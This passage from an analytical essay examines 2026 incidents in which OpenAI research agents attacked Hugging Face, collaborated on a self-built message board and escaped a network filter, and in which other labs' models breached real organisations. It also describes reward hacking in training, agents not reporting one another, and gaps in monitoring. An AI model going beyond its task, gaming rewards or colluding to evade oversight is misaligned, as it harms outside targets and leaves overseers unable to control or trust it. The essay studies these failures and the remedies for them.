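| 4–5 July | Overloaded a shared service that they already controlled | Staff took the service offline and closed the known weaknesses; tests resumed on 7 July |
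| 8–13 July | Built a new message board and attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the attack |
| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert led staff to stop the tests and connect the agents with Hugging Face |

Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI, whose agents were responsible, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data.

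OpenAI made the connection 69 days after the first note. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by nearly half in 69 days. In the simple model of small steps, developers fix each visible fault before they build something stronger, but in this case they did not. People had seen parts of the evidence, but the staff responsible for handling incidents did not understand what it meant.

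In her exchange with the MIRI researcher's defenders, Collier wrote that most known faults in AI had been fairly easy to correct, but that people might still fail to correct them through laziness or a wish for power. This worry differs from Yudkowsky and Soares's because more careful people could remove it. But a fault left uncorrected does just as much harm if it would have been easy to correct.

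### Other incidents and the pauses that followed

Other companies besides OpenAI were affected. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests that the company had set up wrongly, in breaches dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) reported that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September, according to Reuters's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. ETV Bharat reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that his company had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

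The misconfigured tests are weaker evidence about the models' goals than the Hugging Face attack. If a hacking test is mistakenly connected to the real world, a model may attack a real company while staying within what it understood its task to be. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents often wrote that they were going beyond their task.

The companies responded with measures that cost them time and money:

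- OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives on 25 July. *Path to Astra* says that it also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, and held back its largest planned run until 28 August.
- Anthropic paused some training, as Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*, noted. Anthropic's own *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says that the pause covered its riskier reinforcement learning tasks and lasted several weeks.
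- In September OpenAI paused all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. The Press Trust of India reported that the trigger was an agent that got past a network filter on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites during the summer.
- OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) says that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

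The last of these is the best example of correction working as Barnett and colleagues expect. OpenAI found a fault through its own tests, before release, and gave up a product because of it. The escape of an agent on 20 September is evidence against their view. It happened about two months after the Hugging Face attack, while OpenAI was spending heavily on preventing such escapes, though the company stopped the affected run much sooner this time.

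Platformer points out that no law required OpenAI to publish so much detail about the July attack, which means the disclosure depended largely on goodwill. Other companies can learn from a fault only if they hear about it, and a company with more to lose might say less.

### Whether better isolation would have been enough

The agents attacked Hugging Face over the internet. If OpenAI had run its tests on machines with no direct or indirect connection to the outside, the attack could not have happened, regardless of what the agents wanted or how little anyone understood them. A transparent model, like the imaginary system Glass, could have done the same damage if it had the same inclinations. On this view, the incident was a failure of ordinary computer security, and the remedy is the kind of containment Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

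That is right about the immediate harm, but it does not explain why the models were inclined to attack at all. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI called the breach a failure of alignment as much as of security. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that it had rewarded the wrong habits. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received full reward. In another, an agent had to set the time on a social media post but had no tool for doing so. It took control of the machine it was running on and changed the time there. Such cheating and probing became more common as training went on, as did the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents.

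Opacity was part of the reason OpenAI failed to notice the problem. Nobody could tell from the weights that the model had acquired these habits, or that they would one day lead it to attack another company. But the agents also wrote down their reasoning, often very frankly, and OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of such reasoning on its staff's coding work rather than on research runs like these. OpenAI's report says that its present monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this claim in hindsight and has the most to gain from it, but it is plausible because the agents were discussing their plans openly.

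The July attack was an easy case because the agents left a readable record, made no serious attempt to hide from people, and overloaded a service badly enough to set off an alarm. It still took ten weeks to work out what had happened. If a system concealed its reasoning, or did not put it into words, its makers would depend much more on tools for reading a network's internal activity, and those tools are not yet reliable.

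### Whether other AIs can catch the faults

Some people hope that AIs will police one another. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, argues that the July incident was a test of this hope, and that the AIs failed it. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours before the attack joined the attack, and none reported it to a human. Agents that mostly ran on the same model and were helping one another to cheat evidently could not be relied on to report one another.

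But nobody had asked these agents to act as monitors. OpenAI's *auto-review* system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, was not running. When OpenAI later applied it to records of the attack, it flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. The experiment was preliminary, and the reviewed agents had not been trying to fool a reviewer, but it suggests that a dedicated monitor is much more useful than agents without that role.

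The records were too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading in their investigation to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found that it made mistakes and adopted the attackers' point of view too readily. In one case it did not make clear that an agent's disguised attempt to plant malicious code was dishonest. They saw no sign of deliberate lying, but said that they might not have detected it. This should worry both sides, because as incidents grow in scale, people will depend more on opaque systems to find out what other opaque systems have done.

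### Whether the lessons reach stronger systems

OpenAI attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, great persistence and encouragement from other agents. The numbers partly support this. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI also found that the instructions it gives its models in ordinary products could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

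If a fault depends on such particular conditions, developers can avoid them. But a hundredfold reduction is less reassuring when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once. If the same reduction applied directly to the 700 attackers, seven would remain, and a single agent's note was enough to start the message board. People also often ask for impossible things outside tests.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's changes removed the agents' inclination to behave this way or only the opportunity. By agreement, the METR investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists similar questions that METR wants outside researchers to be able to study, including whether a developer's planned remedies would deal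 with the causes. METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

A later result from the UK's AI Security Institute is discouraging. The institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network, without OpenAI's cyber safeguards. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), the model completed an attack that nobody had requested, on targets outside its task, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The rise does not prove that Astra was more willing to attack, because a more skilful model will complete more of the attacks it starts, but the difference matters little to anyone harmed by such an attack.

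Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, said in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra* that the July attack "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* understands her to expect that within six months agents will probably be able to run copies of themselves secretly inside an AI company, which is still far from taking over the world. If that is correct, the next serious fault could be harder to see and to switch off.

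The events of 2026 cannot settle the one-try argument, since every system involved was too weak to win. They do count against its most pessimistic version, in which work on weak systems teaches nothing. Developers learned which kinds of reward had encouraged the cheating, which records they should have been reading and which tests they should not have run. The events also count against the assumption that faults in weak systems will be fixed because they are visible. The July agents provide almost no evidence about faults that stay hidden until a system could win, because they made so little effort to hide from people.
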